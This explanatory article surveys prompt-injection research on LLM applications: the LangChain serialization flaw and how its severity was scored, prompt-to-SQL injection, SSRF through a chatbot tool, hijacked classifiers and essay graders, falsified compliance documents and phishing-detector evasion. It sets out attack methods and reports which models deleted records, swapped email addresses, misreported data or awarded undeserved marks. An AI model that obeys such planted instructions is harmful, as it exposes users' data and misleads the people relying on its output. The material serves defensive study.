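| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | The attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | The attacker needs no prior access |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | (selects the formula) | The harm extends beyond the flawed component's own security boundary |
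| Confidentiality | High | 0.56 | The attacker can obtain information whose loss is serious |
| Integrity | Low | 0.22 | The attacker can alter data only to a limited degree |
| Availability | None | 0 | The service keeps running |

The first four components measure how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The last three measure the harm. The formula first combines them into

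*I* = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

and then, because the scope is changed, converts this to

7.52 × (*I* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*I* − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717

The score is 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) ≈ 9.29, which the system rounds up to 9.3.

The high confidentiality rating reflects the stolen secrets. A flaw can get this rating even if it exposes only some information, provided the loss is direct and serious. FIRST gives an administrator's password as an example. The low integrity rating fits an attacker who can create objects only from an approved list. If the attacker could run any code, all three kinds of harm would normally be rated high, and the score would be 10.0 with the other components unchanged. The score of 9.3 is therefore not evidence of code execution.

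Scope is the most debatable component. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) analysed the flaw in January 2026, and its entry, *CVE-2025-68664*, matches GitHub's assessment on every component except scope, which it rates as unchanged. The formula then multiplies *I* by 6.42 and drops the factor of 1.08, which gives a score of 8.2. The critical range starts at 9.0, so this change lowers the flaw's severity from critical to high.

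Neither record explains its choice, but NVD's seems closer to the published guidance. One example in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* describes a web server that discloses an administrator's password. The guide leaves the scope unchanged and counts only the loss of confidentiality, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to use the password. LangChain runs inside the application and can normally read the same environment variables, so reading one crosses no obvious boundary. The argument for GitHub's rating is that a stolen key may give the attacker access to an account with another company.

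The low rating for attack complexity is also open to question, though it is defensible for the framework as a whole. A low rating means an attacker can expect repeatable success, and a language model may respond differently each time. But an attacker can usually try again, and some of the twelve affected uses don't depend on a model's reply. Rating the complexity high would reduce GitHub's score to 7.5.

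A library's score is also a poor guide to how severe the flaw is in any particular application. FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case and to recalculate for each product. An application that never calls the faulty code would score zero. Cyata cites about 98 million downloads of LangChain in one month, but this figure does not show how many applications were exposed, because automated systems may download the same package many times and not every application uses one of the twelve affected features.

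### The missing step and the new defaults

The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of LangChain's core package. The code that saves data now wraps any ordinary data containing the reserved marker, so the code that loads it treats it as plain data. Like output encoding on a web page, this works whatever the model writes.

Escaping protects only text that the repaired code has written. If an application loads a stranger's file, that file can contain the marker without any wrapping. The same problem could arise with conversation histories saved before the update. The maintainers therefore also changed three defaults in the code that reads saved text. Unless the developer chooses otherwise, LangChain no longer looks up secrets in the environment, it builds a narrower range of objects, and it blocks the template format that can run code.

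These changes can break applications that relied on the old behaviour, though according to LangChain's advisory, most users should not need to change their code. Turning the old settings back on brings back some of the risk, and Cyata advises against restoring the secret lookup for any saved text that the developer does not trust. The update does not address the separate risk from LangChain's components that let a model write database queries.

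Because the fault was in the framework, one update could repair every application that installed it.

LangChain's JavaScript version had almost the same flaw, CVE-2025-68665, which also came from failing to escape the reserved marker. The maintainers published it on the same day. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025), an attacker could obtain secrets if the application had enabled looking them up in the environment, and could create only objects from lists that the application supplied. The fixes are in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the core package and versions 0.3.37 and 1.2.3 of the main one.

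GitHub gave the JavaScript flaw a score of 8.6. MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction* (2025) lists the same ratings as for LangGrinch, except that the impact on integrity is none instead of low. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-68665* lists a high impact on integrity and unchanged scope, for which the formula gives 9.1. Analysts disagreed about how much an attacker could alter, even though the two flaws have the same cause.

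### Whether anyone has used it

There appears to be no public report of a real attack using LangGrinch. On 24 December 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded the status of both flaws as "poc" (proof of concept). *Exploitation*, by the security-flaw coordination centre CERT/CC, defines this status as meaning that there is a public demonstration or a well-known method of attack. The next status up, "active", requires reliable evidence that real attackers are using the flaw.

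According to CISA's guide, such a status reflects what was known at the time and does not predict later attacks. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68664* (2025) shows that the entry for LangGrinch was still the one from December when NVD last updated its record in June 2026, so the entry is weak evidence about the months in between. Rescana's *LangGrinch (CVE-2025-68664)*, an undated post by a security company, also reports public demonstration code but no confirmed mass exploitation.

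Attackers have targeted this kind of software. In September 2026, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported real attacks on Langflow, a different product from LangChain, through a flaw that let outsiders run code without logging in.

An attack using LangGrinch could also be hard to notice, because the application might keep working normally and the owner might learn of the theft only when somebody used the stolen key elsewhere. Rescana suggests searching logs and stored data for the reserved marker in unexpected places and watching for unusual access to environment variables.

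## Chatbots that write database queries and server requests

Some LangChain components let people question a database in ordinary language by running queries that a model writes. An attacker can use these components to read or change records through chat messages. A similar risk arises when a model chooses which web addresses a server contacts.

### From a question to a query

Most business databases take commands in SQL, a language for reading and changing tables. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) is the first systematic study of prompt-to-SQL injection, in which a prompt injection leads a model to write a harmful database command. Its main example is a job-listings site whose database has tables of job postings and of users, with their email addresses and phone numbers.

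Suppose a visitor asks the site's chatbot for the five best-paid jobs in London. LangChain puts the question into a template, together with a description of the tables and an instruction to write a query, and sends the text to the model. The model might reply:

```sql
SELECT title, salary
FROM job_postings
WHERE location = 'London'
ORDER BY salary DESC
LIMIT 5;
```

LangChain stops the model once the query is complete, because otherwise the model would make up the results. It then runs the query, adds the resulting rows to the text and calls the model again to word the answer. LangChain calls this a chain, which runs one query per question. A LangChain agent can run several, and the model uses each result to decide on the next step.

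The visitor has no account on the database, so the query runs under the application's account. On the researchers' test site, this account could read every table and run any command, so the connection used for the London question could also read or delete the users table. A job site without a chatbot may use an equally powerful account, but its visitors can trigger only the queries its developers wrote. When a model writes the queries, a visitor who can steer the model can do anything the account allows.

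### Why instructions in the prompt did not hold

Pedro and colleagues tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5, 30 times each. In three of them, they used LangChain's standard template, which did not restrict what the model could write. With these three attacks they deleted a table, changed a user's phone number and listed all the users' details, and they succeeded every time. They requested the phone number change and the user details in plain English, so an attacker would not need to know SQL for either.

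The researchers then added restrictions to the prompt, including an instruction never to change data and to refuse requests to do so. The model refused a simple attempt to delete the table, but a longer message that imitated the application's own record of a completed request worked every time. The template separates the question, query and answer with plain text labels, which a user can also type.

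Another restriction was a prompt that included the logged-in user's ID number and an instruction to return only that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a user whose ID was both 1 and 2, which matched nobody. But when the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model returned the address. The application had the user's identity from the login but passed it to the model only as text in the prompt, which the user could contradict.

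The last two attacks were indirect injections, with instructions planted in a job posting. One made the chatbot tell other visitors that there were no jobs. It always worked on the chain and 60 percent of the time on the agent. The other made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's and then answer the visitor's question as usual. The attacker could then reset the user's password and take over the account.

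Pedro and colleagues repeated the four attacks on restricted prompts with six more models. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to work as agents. Both direct attacks worked on the other four (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna), as did the false report that there were no jobs. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate, and the researchers could not get it to swap the email address. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the study, reports that they later succeeded.

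### Four defences and their costs

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on a bookshop application with about 212,000 books and two million reviews.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Give the chatbot a database account that can only read | Deleting or changing records, including the email swap | Negligible |
| Rewrite each query so that it covers only the user's own rows | Listing all users; posing as another user | 1.87 milliseconds |
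| Put the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | Listing all users; posing as another user | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Have a second model check query results for planted instructions | Both indirect attacks | 0.35 to 0.51 seconds |

No single defence stopped all seven attacks, but the four together did. The read-only account and the query rewriting do not depend on the model's behaviour. Putting data in the prompt removes the need for some queries, but the model can still write them if the application allows it. This defence also suits only small amounts of data, because longer prompts cost more.

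The second model is the slowest defence, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. Pedro and colleagues later tested three designs on 60 malicious texts. With GPT-3.5 as the checker, the detection rate rose from 55 percent when it received only the query results to 100 percent when it also received the user's question and had to write out its reasoning first. With GPT-4, the same changes lowered the rate from 98 to 93 percent, so the best design may depend on the model.

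On a larger set of 1,120 malicious texts, the best version detected 99.55 percent, missing about five. The set included a model's rewordings of existing attacks, so it is a weaker test of how the checker would handle new kinds of attack. The checker raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but the actual rate could still be up to about 2 percent, since at that rate the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

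### Real applications and newer models

For the expanded study, the researchers installed five open-source applications on their own machines, and two outside security analysts attacked them. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that the researchers considered applicable.

Code in one application, Dataherald, blocked commands that change data, which ruled out both attacks that needed to write to the database. Another, Na2SQL, ran only one query per question, so planted text could not trigger a second. But the researchers could still make both applications give false answers. *Words Become SQL*, a later magazine article by the same researchers (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), concludes that training does not remove the need for controls outside the model.

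Models can also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary questions, a role such as sales analyst, and a list of the tables and columns that role could use. They counted a violation when a model used forbidden data or wrote a query for a question it should have refused.

| Model | Easiest test (Spider) | Middle test (BIRD) | Hardest test (LiveSQLBench) |
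|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7b, a small model specialised in SQL | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

These rates overstate how much data would leak. On the middle test, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations per run, but only 69 of them used forbidden columns. Most of the others used permitted data to answer a question the model should have refused.

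Fei and colleagues also tried leaving the forbidden columns out of the description the models received. Four models then used forbidden columns less often, but GPT-5-mini used them 144 times, up from 69, apparently by guessing their names. Extra training on refusals reduced violations by Llama3-SQLCoder-8b, another specialised model, from about 50 percent to 6 percent on the easiest test, but it then wrongly refused 20 percent of all questions, having refused none before.

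A database with correct permissions would reject any query that used forbidden data, and Fei and colleagues recommend keeping enforcement there. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) points out that models for writing SQL are built on the assumption that database permissions will block forbidden queries later. This assumption fails when an application uses an account with full permissions, because the database will not reject any query for lack of permission.

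This problem also affects more elaborate products. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 3,075 tests on six systems that analyse data for users, including commercial ones from Databricks and Google. They looked for eight weaknesses and could exploit at least five in every system. One of the eight is a shared database account that can read data the user isn't allowed to see.

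### Eight older flaws behind a model

Components other than databases may also act on a model's output. In their August 2026 paper, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a general pattern in which an attacker's text enters an application, a model turns it into structured output, such as a query or a web address, and another component trusts the result. They apply this pattern to eight known classes of web flaw.

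| Class of flaw | What acts on the model's output or stored data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Database | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | Browser | Documented |
| Template injection | Program that fills in page templates on the server | Documented |
| Command injection | Program that runs operating-system commands | Documented |
| Insecure direct object reference | Lookup of a record by its number | Documented |
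| Cross-site request forgery | An AI assistant's stored memory | Constructed |
| XML external entity injection | Program that reads XML documents | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | Tool that fetches web addresses | Constructed, then tested |

The documented classes are based on earlier studies or public reports, such as Rehberger's account of the cross-site scripting flaw in DeepSeek. In the template case, an application passed the model's reply to a template program that could evaluate expressions, so an attacker who controlled the reply could run commands on the server. The command case is CVE-2025-5277, a flaw in a tool that lets AI assistants manage Amazon cloud services. The tool would run an extra command added to a legitimate one. An attacker could get the extra command added by planting an instruction in a file that a programmer later showed to a coding assistant.

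In the object-reference case, a shop's chatbot looked up any order number a visitor typed without checking whose order it was. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian worked out the constructed cases by analogy. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request to another site. In their version, the request writes a false fact into an AI assistant's memory, and the assistant may use that fact days later. Writing the fact does not require a prompt injection. In the XML scenario, the model produces a document that refers to a private file, and the program reading the document fetches the file. Both scenarios are plausible, but the paper does not test them.

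### TicketOracle

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly. To test this attack, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a concert site whose assistant has one tool that fetches any web address the model supplies. The same machine runs an administrative service that can list and delete users. This service accepts requests only from its own machine, so the assistant can contact it but a visitor cannot do so directly.

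The assistant is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The administrative service accepts requests from the assistant because of where it runs and cannot detect that a visitor chose the address. The job site's chatbot is also a confused deputy when it uses the application's database account for a visitor.

In four scenarios, the attacker typed instructions into the chat to find out which services were running on the machine, obtain user records, delete data, or trigger an action that returned no visible result. In the fifth, an indirect injection, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review that the assistant read when another visitor asked about the event. The researchers made ten attempts per model and scenario in April 2026. They ran the indirect attack with both the ordinary system prompt and a stricter one that listed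 the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

| Model | Find services | Obtain records | Delete data | No visible result | Indirect, ordinary prompt | Indirect, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
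| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the seven models deleted data in every attempt, but GPT-oss never disclosed the user records, while Gemini often did. A model's behaviour in one scenario therefore poorly predicted its behaviour in another.

The scores of zero out of ten are weaker evidence than they look. Ten independent failures would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 26 percent, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. These attempts were not independent, because the researchers made all ten in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter as the request was repeated. The scores of ten out of ten have the same problem, since a model that has complied once may be more likely to comply again.

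The researchers' success counts may also understate the harm. Except in the scenario with no visible result, they counted an attempt as a success only if the assistant both sent the request and reported the outcome, so deleting a user without mentioning it counted as a failure.

With the stricter prompt, all seven models resisted the direct attacks, a better result than Pedro and colleagues' restrictions achieved in 2023. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also failed to reproduce similar techniques on the newer models, but they did not try to refine their attacks, so a more persistent attacker might still have succeeded.

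For the indirect attack, Llama's result went from 6 to 10 under the stricter prompt, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian had also changed the planted review, adding a false claim that the list of permitted addresses had grown. The comparison therefore does not establish their conclusion that the stricter prompt made the attack more effective on this model. It does show that Llama would go beyond the list in its system prompt because of a sentence in a review.

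### An existing weakness or a new one

TicketOracle fits Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's argument that the model usually does not create the underlying flaw. Its tool fetched any address and its administrative service required no login, so a web form that fetched addresses for visitors would have exposed the same service. The shop's order lookup would also have leaked through an ordinary web page. In both cases, the application made the attack possible and the model affected how often it succeeded.

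The argument applies less well to prompt-to-SQL injection. The standard remedy for ordinary SQL injection is a parameterised query, in which the developer fixes the command and the database treats the visitor's text only as a value. When the model writes the whole command, there is no fixed command to protect. The database account may already have had too many permissions, but the vulnerability came from the decision to let a model replace the code that had limited visitors to a few safe queries.

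Correct permissions would not have prevented the false report that there were no jobs. The database returned the correct rows to someone who was allowed to see them, and the model then misreported them.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

A read-only database account stops a chatbot from deleting or changing records, whatever query the model writes. It does not protect private data in tables the account can read. It also does not stop a query large enough to overload the database, which Wang and colleagues list as a separate risk. The application therefore also needs limits on time and memory.

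Restrictions on a chatbot's server requests have to cover what each request does. TicketOracle's tool could send only GET requests, which by web convention are for reading data, but the administrative service deleted users in response to them.

Row-level permissions limit each user to certain records within a table. Without them, a chatbot that can look up one user's email address can look up everyone's. The query rewriting that Pedro and colleagues tested enforces this kind of limit, and some databases, including PostgreSQL, can enforce it themselves. The user's identity must come from the login, not from the conversation. If all users share one database account, the application also has to pass the user's identity to the database.

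With fixed query templates, developers write the queries in advance, and the model only chooses one and fills in values such as a city or a date. Pedro and colleagues recommend this over letting the model write SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of such systems, also lists parameterised queries as a countermeasure, along with read-only access and checks on the output. However, users can ask only the kinds of question that the developers expected, which removes much of the reason for using a model. A template also needs to check that the requested record belongs to the user, since the shop's chatbot used a fixed lookup and still disclosed other people's orders.

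Network restrictions limit which machines and services the application can contact. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all destinations not on an approved list. They also advise letting the model supply only an event's identifier and having the application's own code build the address from it. In TicketOracle, a firewall between the server and the rest of the network would not have helped, because the harmful requests never left the machine. The restriction would have to apply on the machine itself, or the administrative service would have to require a login.

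Even correct permissions can expose private information when an application combines several permitted answers. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user may see tax totals but not individual records. The user asks for the total for all regions and then for all regions except North, which has only one taxpayer. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax. To prevent this, the application could refuse totals that cover too few people, limit the number of queries, or add small random errors to the results.

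## Classifiers, graders and generated documents with valid format but false content

A false answer, like the job site chatbot's report that there were no vacancies, can do more harm when software acts on it. Many applications use a language model to choose a category, give a mark or fill in a form, and developers often restrict the output's format so that other programs can read it. An attacker may still influence which permitted answer the model gives.

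### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding rules out some tokens before the software picks.

The developer supplies a schema, which describes the permitted output, for example an object with one field whose value must be one of four letters. As Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) explain in *ExtractBench*, a study of how well models extract data from documents, the provider compiles the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next at any point. The software then repeats four steps:

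1. The model calculates a probability for every token.
2. The software sets the probability of each token that the grammar forbids to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
4. The grammar moves to the next position in the output.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *V* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

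*p′*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ_{*u* ∈ *V*} *p*(*u*)

for permitted tokens and zero for all others. The result fits the schema, but no step compares it with the facts. When Ferguson and colleagues had GPT-5 extract data from credit agreements with the schema enforced, it got 70 percent of the fields right.

Even the guarantee of valid format has limits. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compares several constrained-decoding frameworks and finds that they support different parts of the JSON Schema standard. Some rules can't go into a schema. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gives the example of checking that two fields agree, which the application has to do afterwards.

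Providers also reject schemas that are too complex. Ferguson and colleagues ran 210 extractions with the schema in the prompt and got valid output from 51 percent. With the schema enforced, the share fell to 37 percent, partly because every provider refused the schema for résumés.

### One of four letters

Suppose a news site uses a model to sort articles, and constrained decoding limits the reply to A (world), B (sports), C (business) or D (science and technology). In a direct injection, someone submits a football report with an added instruction to file it under world news. The probabilities below are invented.

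| | A | B | C | D | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article, model's probabilities | 2% | 76% | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Ordinary article, after the restriction | 2.5% | 95% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 0% |
| Article with injection, model's probabilities | 60% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| Article with injection, after the restriction | 75% | 18.75% | 3.75% | 2.5% | 0% |

The restriction divides the probability of each of the four letters by their total, 0.8, so their order stays the same. The site most likely receives an A. This reply is one character long and on the list, so it passes every format check, and the football report appears under world news.

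The restriction can also remove a useful answer, since the "other tokens" might have included the start of a warning that the article contained an instruction. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports a related effect in a test where models chose from a list of tools. Enforcing the list lowered one small model's reliability score from 83.6 to 60.9 percent, probably because it led the model to name a tool even when none was suitable. A list that includes "none of these" would let the model reject the other options, although an attacker could then try to make it choose "none of these".

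### Hijacked news classifiers

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) tested almost exactly this case in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. They had five systems sort news articles into the same four categories, added a note to each article, and counted a hijack when the system returned the wrong category they had chosen in advance. They call this indirect injection, although it would be direct if the attacker submitted the article.

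Three of the systems were general language models, and two were decision models, which can only choose among the options they are given. All five provided a probability for each category, so the researchers could test a common safeguard called a confidence gate, which sends an answer to a person when the probability of the chosen category is below a cutoff. They set the cutoff on ordinary articles so that the gate would flag about 5 percent of them.

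One version of the note falsely claimed that someone had verified the attacker's category. Another added a sentence that called the category certain. In the larger of two runs, with 400 test articles, the results were:

| System | Hijacked by plain note | Of these, missed by gate | Hijacked by note claiming certainty | Of these, missed by gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 36% | 100% | 95% |
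| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 (decision model) | 1% | 2 of 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 10% | 68% | 16% | 59% |

In a test that pooled fifteen kinds of injected text, a randomly chosen hijacked answer was less confident than a randomly chosen honest one 92 to 93 percent of the time. The gate still missed many hijacks. Most honest answers were nearly certain, so to avoid constant false alarms it could flag only the least confident answers. In the smaller run, the confidence cutoffs for the three language models were between 62 and 72 percent, so the invented hijack in the table of letters, with 75 percent confidence, would have passed.

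The claim of certainty made the gate almost useless on the language models, because the typical hijacked answer then had a probability of 96 to 99 percent, about as high as that of an answer that wasn't hijacked. An attacker can add such a claim without access to the model.

The plain-note figures are less stable. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly set GPT-6 Luna's cutoff on 100 randomly chosen articles, the share of missed hijacks was usually between 24 and 64 percent. Even without an attack, the systems classified only 83 to 86 percent of articles correctly in the larger run.

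Checking the category with another language model did not help. When the note claiming certainty hijacked one of the three models, each of the others gave the same false category 99 to 100 percent of the time. Clear markers around the article, together with rules to treat everything between them as data, helped much more. With the rules in the system message, the note hijacked the classification of 1 to 3 percent of articles on the three models, compared with 33 percent on GPT-6 Luna when the same rules came after the question.

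The decision models resisted these notes better but were still vulnerable to attacks tailored to them. When the researchers queried each model to find effective wording, the resulting text hijacked Microsoft-Decision-1 on 95 percent of articles and Jev on 78 percent.

### Models that can only choose

Two September 2026 studies of an earlier version of Jev had very different results. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) gave it 510 cases in which a tool's result contained a malicious instruction (an indirect injection). Jev had to choose between finishing the user's task, using the same tool again and taking the attacker's action. It chose the attacker's action in 1.8 percent of cases. The rate rose to 3.5 percent after Wu and Lim used the probabilities Jev returned to improve the attack, with 24 attempts per case.

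In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on 862 questions from areas such as customer support and content moderation, then attacked only those it had answered correctly. Their twelve attack methods changed 46.3 percent of these answers to wrong ones, while repeating the questions without an attack changed only 0.17 percent. Commands to ignore the task and return a particular answer worked 92 percent of the time.

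Attack strength probably explains much of the difference. Wu and Lim combined a small set of fixed phrases, while Hu and colleagues had a language model write new text for each question and improve it using up to 96 queries. The tasks also differed. Wu and Lim's attacker needed Jev to choose an action unrelated to the user's request, while many of Hu and colleagues' questions asked for a judgement about the attacker's text.

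Hu and colleagues also tested plausible but invalid arguments for a wrong answer, which worked 77.2 percent of the time. This isn't quite prompt injection, because the arguments contain no instructions. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to process the argument, which could still lead it to the wrong answer.

The researchers also simulated a service that acts on answers with at least 80 percent confidence and sends the rest to a person. Of the decisions that the service would have made automatically without an attack, the attacks sent 41.3 percent to a person, which would help an attacker who only wanted to overwhelm the reviewers. The service still made the other 58.7 percent automatically, and 23.5 percent of those were wrong, so about 14 percent of the attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action (0.587 × 0.235 ≈ 0.138).

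### Marks for instructions

A student can carry out a direct injection by adding instructions to an essay that an LLM will grade. The grader still returns a number within the permitted range, so an undeserved full mark looks the same as an earned one.

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested prompt injection on 100 ninth-grade essays from a trial of Estonia's national exams. They added one sentence to the end of each essay, telling the grader to award the maximum. GPT-4.1 marked each essay with and without the sentence, giving 0 to 3 points in each of nine categories.

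The sentence raised the total by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. In the main part of the study, GPT-4.1 had given ninth-grade essays an average of about 17.8 points, which left about 9.2 to gain. If the 100 essays were typical, the sentence added about 70 percent of the available points (6.43 / 9.2 ≈ 0.70).

This was a small test of one model, and the prompt contained no protection. Karjus and colleagues intend such systems to assist human examiners, who would probably notice a sentence addressed to the grader.

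Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested five models on answers to 30 questions in subjects including chemistry and essay writing. Their attacker was a student who had not seen the questions or the marking scheme and so used the same injected text in every answer. An attack succeeded if it raised the answer's mark. The average success rate was 56.9 percent. Attacks on answers that already had full marks could not succeed by this measure, so the rate may understate how often the graders followed the injected text.

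Li and colleagues compared handwritten instructions, instructions that another model refined by trial and error, and a long series of invented examples in which poor answers received full marks. The examples worked best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both kinds of instruction more than 90 percent of the time but was more vulnerable to the examples, which contain no explicit command to ignore the marking scheme. Even with a warning in the grader's prompt, the examples raised marks by an average of 12 to 40 percent of the full scale, depending on the model.

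Automatic refinement worked less well than the handwritten instructions. The researchers attribute this to the feedback, since the attacking model could learn from a mark whether an attempt had failed but not why. A restricted answer therefore has a security benefit, because an attacker can learn less from it. Returning detailed probabilities reduces that benefit, as both studies of Jev used them to improve their attacks.

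A mark alone gives the teacher no explanation. When the graders' output included written reasoning, it often contained a remark about following an updated instruction. Li and colleagues used these remarks to detect attacks, but this method would not work if the schema allowed only a number.

### False statements in compliance documents

Companies are beginning to use language models to turn technical documents into standard forms, such as safety summaries, inspection reports and customs declarations. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, November 2026) tested six such tasks with invented source documents. The injected instructions had their intended effect in 65.1 percent of 3,000 trials.

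| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The paper gives the Claude model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another. The other four models are old, and three of them are small, so the overall rate is a poor guide to current leading models.

Success depended as much on the kind of change as on the model. Attacks that inserted false values, such as a wrong price, were the most successful, working every time on GPT-4o and 45 percent of the time on Claude. Attacks that made a model leave out required information worked only 5 percent of the time on Claude, but their overall success rate ranged from 27 percent for maintenance orders to 78 percent for inspection reports. Attacks that made a model disclose confidential information worked 40 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 2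 percent on Claude.

Watson and colleagues suggest that instructions to insert false values succeed because they resemble ordinary corrections. People preparing documents often tell a model that a figure is wrong. The model cannot check the figure unless the application provides another source.

The attack succeeded 57 percent of the time when the researchers placed the instruction in the source document, and 73.2 percent of the time when they placed it at the end of the prompt, where a malicious user could type it. An instruction in the source document is an indirect attack if the document comes from a third party.

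In one procurement task, the source document contained an instruction to change the price to one cent. Claude kept the true price of $11,040 and reported the attempt to the reader in a comment field. In another case, it used the comment field to warn that a confidential section seemed out of place, but leaked the confidential reference number by copying it into the warning.

The figures come from a program that searched the output for signs of each attack. Such a search could count a warning as a successful attack if the warning repeated the false value. Watson and colleagues also did not check whether the models' documents were accurate when there was no attack.

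### Output that stops the pipeline

An attacker may also want the output to be unusable. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) studies systems that use a language model to detect phishing websites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords. The owner of a phishing site can carry out an indirect injection by hiding instructions in the page.

Some of the hidden instructions specified a different data format or renamed the required fields, so that the next program could not read the result. Others were meant to make the model refuse the task or write until it ran out of space. In several cases, the model still recognised the phishing site and listed the signs in its explanation, but the structured part of its reply was corrupted, so the system recorded no valid verdict.

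The researchers created 2,000 phishing pages and counted an attack as successful whenever the system failed to return a valid "phishing" verdict. With a simple prompt, the attack success rates were 39.9 percent for GPT-5, 64.7 percent for Gemma 3, 65.1 percent for Grok 4 Fast and 84.7 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. These rates include refusals and unreadable output as well as false verdicts. Most successes were probably false verdicts, since the most effective technique presented the page as something harmless, such as a security exercise.

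The effect of a malformed reply depends on how the application handles it. If the application lets a page through whenever the detector gives no answer, stopping the detector helps the attacker as much as fooling it. If the application blocks the page or refers it to a person, the attack causes a delay but does not hide the site. If the application keeps retrying the model, the attacker can run up its costs.

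Koide and colleagues added a program that checks each reply against the schema, repairs small errors and treats large ones as possible signs of manipulation. They combined it with stricter instructions and a list of companies' real web addresses. Together, these measures reduced the attack success rate to 0.3 percent on GPT-5, but only to 61.7 percent on Llama 4 Maverick.

However, malformed output is weak evidence of an attack. Verma found 1,126 invalid replies in 3,997 attempts (28 percent) in a test without attacks, where the models received the schema only in the prompt. The most common fault was harmless formatting around the data. Removing it made only 48 percent of the affected replies valid, because the rest had a second fault. An application that repairs a reply therefore has to check it again.

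Constrained decoding prevents some of these failures, since the model cannot rename a field or switch to another data format. A long reply can still be cut off if it reaches the length limit before the grammar allows it to end.

### Restricting answers about security logs

If restricting a model's answer limits an attacker's influence, it should lower the attack's success rate. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, May 2026) tested this on network traffic records. An attacker can carry out an indirect injection by putting text in these records, for example in the web address of a request.

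The model was GPT-4o mini, released in 2024 and already old at the time of the study. It had to label each event as benign, suspicious or malicious. The strongest attack on this task was a false claim that a person in authority had approved the event. The model labelled this share of the 120 malicious events benign:

| Protection | Malicious events labelled benign |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Tags around each field, with a rule that the contents are data | 15% |
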